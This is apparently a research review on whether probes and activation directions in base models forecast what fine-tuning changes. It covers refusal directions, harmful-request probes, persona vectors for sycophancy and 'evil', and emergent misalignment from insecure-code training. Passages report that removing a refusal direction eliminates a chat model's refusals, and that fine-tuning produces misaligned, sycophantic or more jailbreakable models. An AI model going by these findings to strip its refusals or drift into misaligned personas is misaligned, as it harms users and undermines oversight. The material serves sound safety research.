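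For four models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. It closed 11% of the gap for four distilled models and essentially none for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model scored 45.6%, the hybrid 44.0% and the distilled model 94.3%.

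The fairest comparison is between two models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached about 97% on GSM8K. The hybrid closed 94% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 32% for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has, while distillation also adds new ones. They acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right vectors for the distilled models.

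This result is consistent with the steering experiment, in which no vector made base Llama backtrack either. The base model seems to supply one input to backtracking, and training seems to have built much of what turns that input into behavior. A forecast that the fine-tuned model would reuse the direction would have been right but would have covered only a small part of what the model learned.

### Probes for harmful requests, applied to successors

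Developers often use probes to detect harmful requests, and they would save work if a probe still functioned after the next round of training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model: a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek and a chat model from the base model's developer.

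The main test used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Each probe was tested only on types of prompt absent from its training data. The measure is again the AUC, which here is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. In the table, the old probe was trained on the base model and the new probe on its successor.

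| Base model | Old probe on base | Distilled: old / new probe | Rotation | Chat: old / new probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

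The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, while the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. With 450 prompts, somewhat larger losses are still possible (for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval extends to −0.045), but the results were similar across the four model families. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) had already found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that probes trained on base models sometimes work on their chat versions.

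Ward and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.74 between the base model's backtracking vector and the distilled model's, an angle of about 42 degrees. In the same pair of models, Tsatsos found a cosine of about 0.82 for the safety direction and similar values for most directions built from unrelated labels. The two studies may scale activations differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a cosine of 0.74 does not suggest that training specially preserved the backtracking direction. The steering results are much better evidence of reuse than the cosine is.

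### How a boundary survives a rotation

Activations can be pictured as points on a map, with unsafe prompts clustered in the east, safe prompts in the west, and the probe's boundary running north to south between them. If fine-tuning moves the unsafe cluster north, parallel to the boundary, the direction from the safe cluster to the unsafe one rotates, for example from due east to 30 degrees north of east. Every unsafe prompt is still as far east of the boundary as it was, so the old probe makes the same decisions. A new probe could do better because it could also use the north-south difference.

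The line between the clouds could instead swing round like a compass needle without getting longer. The east–west gap then shrinks to cos 30°, or 87%, of its former size. If both clouds are round and follow the same bell curve, then

AUC = Φ(Δ/√2)

where Δ is the gap in units of the spread. An AUC of 0.93 would fall only to about 0.90, so even this kind of rotation does limited damage.

In both versions of the picture, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation a new probe could find, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore. Because real clouds aren't round, a trained probe does not point exactly from one mean to the other, so the angle between the means only roughly predicts how much separation the probe loses.

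The AUCs also give some evidence about amplification. In all eight cases, a new probe on the successor scored higher than the old probe did on the base model, so training generally made unsafe prompts easier to separate. In the distilled models, the old probe showed little or none of this improvement, so most of what distillation added seems to lie outside the old probe's direction.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, converting the AUCs with the formula above gives an increase of about 13% in the old probe's separation, and a new probe's separation is about 30% larger than in the base model. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the corresponding figures are about 30% and 69%. Chat training apparently strengthened the old signal and added another. The percentages are rough because they assume bell curves, but the forecast was for an increase of this kind, not an unchanged AUC.

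### What the probes were reading

A surviving probe is evidence about harmfulness only if it actually detects harmfulness. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on only the text of the prompts. The best one used short sequences of letters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the probes on the base models. A classifier using only the number of characters scored 0.508, close to chance.

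The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 there, and the text classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was 0.03.

At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts, although their AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than about 0.04. Since AUC depends only on how the prompts rank, the direction still separated toxic from harmless prompts about as well as before, but the scores had probably drifted upward overall, which made the default threshold too low.

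Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) are more critical of such probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on chat models to tell harmful questions from ordinary ones, and accuracy exceeded 98% on questions from the same datasets. A classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well on those questions. But a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on one set of harmful questions recognized only 29% of those in another set, HarmBench.

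Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful questions to remove the harm but keep the form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The Llama probe classified only 21% of the harmless versions of one dataset as harmless, but its accuracy rose to 96% when they rephrased these questions. Their probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words like "kill". They conclude that such probes mostly respond to trigger words and to the phrasing of instructions.

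This result reflects the probes' training data more than what the models represent. Harm and wording were correlated in those datasets, and the study of 37 text features showed that in such cases a probe learns whichever feature separates the activations more. Harmfulness was among the weakest features in that study. XSTest avoids much of this problem because its alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless requests.

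The problem still matters for transfer. A chat model has to process the word "bomb" just as its base model does, so a probe that detects trigger words would probably work as well after fine-tuning as one that detects harm. The fact that a probe still works after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show which of the two it detects.

### Truth keeps its direction, and refusal mostly does not

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two other directions in Llama-3.1-8B and two successors. The truth direction is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with "China" instead. The refusal direction is the corresponding difference between harmful requests and ordinary instructions, taken at the layer and token where it steered refusals best. One successor, called SFT here, had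 only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The other, Instruct, is the developer's finished chat model.

The truth direction changed little through training. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe came within four percentage points of a probe trained on Instruct, and it did better on three of them. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction also switched the successors' answers between "true" and "false" about as well as their own directions did.

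Du and colleagues present these numbers as evidence of transfer, but we can also use them to test for amplification. The table shows how strongly the base model's truth direction shifted each model's answers, averaged over the six sets, where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete reversal.

| Family | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | not given | 0.74 |

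The old direction's effect grew in every column. It grew on all six sets for SFT and for Mistral, but fell slightly on two for Llama's Instruct model. This looks like modest amplification of a direction that was already easy to read in the base model, as the forecast predicts. Alternatively, tuned models may respond more readily to a push in any direction when they have to answer "true" or "false". Repeating the experiment with random directions would help settle this.

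For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions of both successors and was a poor substitute for them in steering. The next table gives the share of prompts each Llama model refused.

| Model | Harmful prompts: unchanged / own direction removed / base direction removed | Harmless prompts: unchanged / own direction added / base direction added |
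|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% / 17% / 17% | 1% / 59% / 59% |
| SFT | 99% / 79% / 99% | 1% / 100% / 85% |
| Instruct | 98% / 1% / 95% | 0% / 100% / 8% |

Removing Instruct's own direction almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's direction hardly changed them. A probe that separated harmful from harmless requests in the base model would not have identified the direction that Instruct's refusals depend on.

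The results vary across models, however. Adding the base model's direction made SFT refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% in the base model, so by this measure the direction had a larger effect in SFT than in the base model, and almost none in Instruct. SFT and Instruct were trained separately, so they are not two stages of one run. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction cut the chat model's refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, and removing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction reduced refusals only from 98% to 87%, while removing the chat model's own direction eliminated them.

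The choice of token may exaggerate the change in Llama. Du and colleagues took the base model's direction four tokens from the end of the prompt and the Instruct model's at the last token, and they formatted the two models' prompts differently. But for Gemma, they used the same layer and position in both models, and the base model's direction still mostly failed.

The refusal results are compatible with the successful transfer of probes for harmful requests. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, but they measure different things. Tsatsos probed the prompts as plain text, outside any chat format, and did not test the models' behavior. Du and colleagues chose the direction that most strongly affected refusals. A chat model can still recognize harmful requests much as its base model did, while a new direction determines whether it refuses them.

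### One base model, three refusal directions

The way a model learns to refuse also affects its refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests by three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on example answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then computed a refusal direction in each model from the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

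Each training method produced a different refusal direction, and all of them differed from the base model's. In all three model families, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO directions was 0.72 to 0.8.

The strength of the direction also differed between training methods. Nguyen and colleagues divided the gap between harmful and harmless prompts by the average size of the activations at each layer. In Llama and Qwen models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, this ratio peaked at about layer 22 or later and then declined. In those trained with reasoning, it rose only gradually through the network. This may be partly because a model that reasons first does not have to compute whether to refuse by the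 end of the prompt, where the other models start their answers.

This is a serious problem for a forecast based only on the base model. A probe on base Llama has one accuracy and one direction, so it gives the same prediction for all three training runs, but those runs ended with three different directions. The changed prompts in the 37-feature study raised a similar difficulty. A better forecast has to include information about the training, as the work on persona vectors tries to do.

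The comparison has some weaknesses. ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000, so the methods also differed in training data. Qwen3-8B already had a reasoning mode before the experiment, which suggests that it wasn't purely a base model. Control directions would help rule out general drift, although drift would not easily explain why the three methods grouped the same way in every model family.

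### Persistence without amplification

A probe can stay just as accurate after training even when training has amplified nothing. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the base models' probes on checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. The AUC could hardly have changed more, because training had barely changed the activations on these prompts, with cosines of 0.9998 or more between each checkpoint and its base model.

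A probe can keep working after fine-tuning even if the behavior gets weaker. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a probe could recover answers that the fine-tuned model had stopped giving. A probe that still works therefore shows that the information persists in a form the old boundary can separate, but not that the behavior has increased, which amplification requires.

Whether a feature counts as amplified also depends on which quantity is measured. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed dictionary of features to describe activations throughout a training run, and counts a feature as amplified if its average activation rises between the base model and the end of the run. This is a stricter condition than the feature surviving training, but a weaker one than the feature separating its target class better. If a complaint feature rises by 3 units on every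 email, complaint or not, its average rises by 3, but the model can tell complaints apart no better than before.

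## Adding the training data to the forecast: persona vectors

A probe score describes only the model, so it could not have distinguished Nguyen and colleagues' three training methods. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use the training data as well. They find a direction for a character trait in the model before training, then measure how far a dataset would push the model along it.

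### A direction from two opposite instructions

To find a direction for sycophancy, the experimenter writes one instruction that asks for sycophantic answers and another that asks for honest ones, and the model answers the same questions under each. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The experimenter keeps only coherent answers that show the intended behavior and averages each one's activations over its tokens at a chosen layer. The persona vector is

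v = mean activation of sycophantic answers − mean activation of honest answers

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows this protocol with 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait.

Let v̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The shift during fine-tuning is then

shift = v̂ · (mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before)

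where both means come from the same prompts. If the average position along v̂ moves from 1.5 to 4, the shift is 2.5. This number requires the finished model, so it can help explain what training did but can't forecast it.

### Projection difference

For a forecast, the experimenter compares the responses in the training data with the responses the original model would write to the same prompts:

projection difference = mean of v̂·a(x, y) − mean of v̂·a(x, y′)

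Here x is a prompt, y is the training response, y′ is the model's own response, and a is the original model's average activation over the response.

Suppose there are two datasets with three prompts each.

| Dataset | Training responses along v̂ | Model's own responses along v̂ | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on business plans | 5, 4, 6 (mean 5) | 1, 3, 2 (mean 2) | 3 |
| Wedding toasts | 7, 6, 8 (mean 7) | 6, 7, 8 (mean 7) | 0 |

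The toasts contain more flattery than the business feedback, but the model already writes flattering toasts, so only the business feedback pushes it to become more sycophantic. Without the subtraction, the toasts would look like the more dangerous dataset.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) connect this formula to influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They apply an influence function to the model's position along v instead of its output, then simplify it until only the projection difference remains. The full expression contains a matrix M for how strongly a change learned on the training prompt carries over to a test prompt. In one drastic simplification, they replace M with the identity matrix, as if everything carried over equally.

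In Kumar and colleagues' linear model, M would be the identity matrix multiplied by x·u, the overlap between the two inputs. Projection difference therefore estimates how strongly an example pushes along v, but not how far the effect spreads to other inputs.

### What the correlations support

*Persona Vectors* used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The traits included evil (actively seeking to harm or manipulate people) and sycophancy. The training sets included bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematics with mistakes, and objectionable opinions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes the main result as a strong correlation between the shift along a vector and how much the tuned model expressed the trait. Projecting the data onto the vectors before training also helped identify datasets that would later produce a trait.

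Only the second result is a forecast. Forecasting is also easier when the synthetic datasets range from harmless to blatantly bad, since a person who read them could probably rank many of them correctly.

Kowal and colleagues ran a harder test on individual examples, using the same two models and two traits. They built four datasets with equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples, ranked the examples by several methods, and retrained the models on selected subsets. Projection difference and a simpler version without the subtraction did well when the training topic was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. Both did much worse on mathematics mistakes, where the simpler version sometimes failed completely. Methods that ignore M should be expected to fail this way, because an arithmetic mistake has little in common with a test question about revenge.

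The full influence calculation on the vector was more reliable, but it took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for projection difference.

On real conversations, the simpler version did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simpler version ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all very low on a 100-point scale, so the result is better evidence that the method saves data than that it prevents serious harm.

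### Do base models have these vectors?

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the instruction with a description of a character, such as someone named Alex who wants to cause harm, and recast the questions as situations the character faces. In OLMo-3-7B, this produced working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors, but they could still steer the finished chat model.

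This supports part of the original forecast, because later training kept using trait directions that the base model already had. But how readily the base model expressed a trait was a poor predictor of how strong the trait's vector was. Vectors from checkpoints that seldom produced the trait when prompted could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. The experiments tested steering, but they did not test whether projection differences computed in a base model predict the results of fine-tuning.

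### Fine-tuning as an added constant vector

A shift that correlates with a behavior may not cause it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a shift is enough to produce the generalization seen after fine-tuning. In one task, the model learns distances and directions between real cities and a "City 12345", then has to name the city and answer other questions about it. In another, it learns to choose the riskier of two options, then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

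The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on a single layer and recorded what the update added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors almost all lay along the same line, so the update worked much like adding one constant vector.

When a vector extracted from the update was added to the original model, it reproduced some of the generalization, though less reliably than LoRA did. A single vector trained from scratch, with all the model's weights frozen, did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks without a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior). Adding a single vector can therefore be enough to produce the generalization, presumably because the later layers can already use the concept it represents.

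The direction was hard to predict, though. If City 12345 is London, the obvious candidate is the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". That vector also worked in early layers, but the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity to such candidates. Vectors trained with different random seeds also overlapped little with one another.

Several quite different directions can evidently produce the same behavior, which makes the distinction between amplifying an existing direction and learning a new one less clear. A model may use a concept it already has without strengthening the direction an experimenter measured.

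The result also comes from a restricted kind of training. LoRA on all layers almost completely failed the generalization tests for the city task and a similar task about unnamed mathematical functions. Other work suggests that constant shifts are still fairly common. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong biases in activations after narrow fine-tuning and could identify the training topic from them. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full reinforcement learning for most combinations of model and dataset. LoRA usually closed the remaining gap, so some of the improvement seems to need more than a constant vector.

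### Removing a direction during training

Even if adding a vector is enough to produce a behavior, ordinary fine-tuning might produce the same behavior in another way. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* by removing chosen directions during training.

Their main example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could also start giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Casademunt and colleagues look for directions connected with the unwanted behavior, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into a large set of features). For each unwanted direction d, of length 1, they change every activation h during training to

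h − (h·d)d

The model can't use its position along d to fit the training data, so it has to fit the data another way. After training, this restriction is removed and the model is tested normally.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the best version reduced misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The coding model still wrote insecure code in 84.8% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning in a replication by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. It learned most of the narrow task with much less broad misalignment, which is good evidence that the misalignment depended on the removed directions.

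Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, got a more extreme result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a careful one, and extracted four directions per topic from the differences. Removing a set of such directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behavior that the data was supposed to teach. The model may have avoided broad misalignment because it learned very little from the bad examples, so this result is weaker evidence about generalization than the coding result.

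Blocking a direction can also push training toward a new one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues estimated a misalignment direction from labeled answers and removed the part of each weight update along it. After one pass through the insecure code, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. After a second pass the rate rose to 3.3%, which they attribute to the model encoding the persona along new directions. Their method restricts only the weight updates, not the activations, so this might not happen with concept ablation.

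### Steering that backfires

*Persona Vectors* also introduced a way to prevent a trait by adding its vector to the activations during fine-tuning, then leaving it out afterward. The added vector makes the training responses more likely, so fine-tuning changes the weights less. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, place this method in a general framework, which predicts that steering against a trait during training will make the model learn more of it.

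Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and subtracted its misalignment direction during training. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs, while subtracting random directions left it at 15% to 19%. They warn that removing a direction may backfire. But subtracting a fixed vector differs from concept ablation, because the model can still move along the direction to compensate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training used this direction than that ablating it would be harmful.

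### One dataset, two outcomes

Drake and Eberstadt's main result is a more serious problem for projection difference. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and its activations moved toward the misalignment direction (cosine 0.11). With full fine-tuning, only 0.3% were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from it (−0.10).

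Projection difference depends only on the original model, the vector and the data, so it gives both runs the same forecast. It would also not have predicted the effect of LoRA's rank, which limits how many independent directions each weight update can use. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a restricted update amplifies the existing persona partly because it can't easily encode a separate solution for insecure code.

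The direction was estimated from models that LoRA had already made misaligned, so the geometric comparison may favor LoRA. The difference in behavior doesn't depend on how the direction was estimated. But full fine-tuning isn't generally safer, because when the training data was bad medical advice, it produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

Using the first step of training instead of a persona vector doesn't solve the problem either. Nadaf measured how much the first update would favor misaligned answers to each test question, and this correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured later in training. Most of the correlation came from some questions being easier to shift than others. The first step on insecure code favored misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned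 answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

### Having a model judge the data

A simpler approach is to have a language model read the dataset and predict its effects. Chen Yueh-Han, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) with more than 5,000 questions about whether training on a dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehavior in a particular model. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior.

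Leading models did poorly, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A more structured method reached 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. In this method, a language model rates how consistently the data pushes toward one kind of misbehavior and how broadly the data encourages misbehavior. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often that kind of misbehavior appeared in other training runs and how often the original model chose bad answers.

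That last number had an AUC of only 0.41 when used alone, and the dataset mattered more than either the model or the kind of misbehavior. The number measures behavior, not activations, but its low AUC supports the view that information about the model alone makes a weak forecast. The benchmark includes closed models whose activations outsiders can't read, so it doesn't allow a full comparison between this method and projection difference. It also measures misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and the benefits of filtering data with these forecasts were unclear in open-ended conversations.

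Reading the data can't work if the relevant signal isn't visible in the text. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that made a model prefer pandas, Ronald Reagan or certain places without mentioning them. GPT-4o detected none of these biases. The paper's method averages the original model's activations over the dataset, then adds a multiple of this average to that model's activations while it answers questions. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favorite.

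| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction of change in three cases, though it greatly underestimated the change in one, and it was wrong about New York. The researchers tried several multiples and reported the best result, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would do as a real forecast. Still, the activations contained some information that a reader could not find in the text.

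### Traits without a vector

Projection difference can detect only traits that someone has named. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 34% to 47%. An experimenter who had vectors only for evil and sycophancy would have had no reason to expect this shift.

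Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish the preferred responses in a dataset from the rejected ones, so they don't have to name the traits in advance. A person then decides which of these features the model should learn. Using this method on Dolci, a public preference dataset, they found that training made the model easier to jailbreak (to trick into breaking its safety rules). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues find the unwanted direction from the weight changes in an initial fine-tuning run. Their method needs no labels, but it can only produce a forecast after that run.

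Naming a trait may not be enough to compute a vector for it, because the model also has to produce clear examples of the trait. The direction may exist even in a model that can't produce them. For some traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard procedure gave no usable vector, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked.

A single vector may also capture only part of a broad trait. Drake and Eberstadt computed separate misalignment directions for models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for uneven variation in the activations, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Code directions from different training runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low overlap. A vector based on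 one kind of misalignment could easily miss another.

Like an old probe, a persona vector can't detect a change in a new direction perpendicular to it. If fine-tuning causes such a change, a projection difference near zero is falsely reassuring, and measuring the shift along the vector after training would miss the change too. Fine-tuning can also affect many personas at once. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on harmful data made its representations of different personas vary along fewer dimensions. The model also gave more extreme and less consistent answers when playing a role. The average position along one persona vector may not reveal this loss of detail.

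## Features that are decodable but unused, and features that are used but not linearly decodable

A forecast based on a probe can fail in two ways. It gives a false alarm if the probe reads a feature well but the model doesn't use the feature and fine-tuning doesn't strengthen it. It misses if the probe reads a feature poorly but fine-tuning makes good use of it. The backtracking direction in Llama would probably have been a miss, since it detected backtracking poorly but could cause it. The standard experiments on false alarms, from 2019 and 2020, used models that are now old. Two recent studies revisit the question with newer methods.

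### Probes that learn random labels

A probe can score well because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by comparing part-of-speech tagging with a control task that gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random. Voita and Titov's probes later memorized labels of this kind.

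They then defined a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On activations from ELMo, which both studies used, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on real tags may just reflect a greater capacity to memorize. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on real tags.

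Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorize.

Other researchers objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for it is a pure memorizer, so the task has little in common with language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The activations encode word identity, which also helps a probe predict random tags, so the control score doesn't depend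 on the probe alone.

Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

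A selective probe is unlikely to owe its score to memorization. The model may still have no use for the feature.

### Properties that a task cannot use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A second version had the same number of examples but mixed tenses. They then probed the networks trained on each version for tense, using other sentences.

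For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was almost the same after past-tense training (82.8%) and mixed training (82.9%). Accuracy was also similar when the probe predicted whether the sentence's subject was singular or plural (78.8% against 79.5%), and likewise for its object (75.5% against 76.1%).

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, which the networks started with and then adjusted. When the same kind of network started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, the tense probe's accuracy was 61.4% instead of 82.5%. The experiment therefore resembles small-scale pretraining and fine-tuning. A property that was decodable at the start stayed decodable through training on a task that didn't need it, so probing the finished model would not have shown whether the task needed it.

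Networks can even retain noise. In a synthetic task, they were given pairs of strings and had to classify whether both began with the same letter, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less easily in networks with smaller activations.

The main comparison has some weaknesses. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they weren't linear. The rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. It's also unclear how much tense helps with the ordinary version of the task. If it helps very little, neither network would have gained much by using it, and we would expect similar probe scores.

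### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's activations and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words. Deleting one direction isn't enough for this, because a fresh probe may find the same information elsewhere, as Jiang later showed. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion:

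1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the directions it uses out of the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop once it does no better than about one point above always guessing the most common label.

They did this at BERT's last layer, then used the output layer to predict each word from the cleaned activation. The input included the words to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

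| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
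| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a decodable but unused feature. The probe detected them far better than chance, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Removing broad part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

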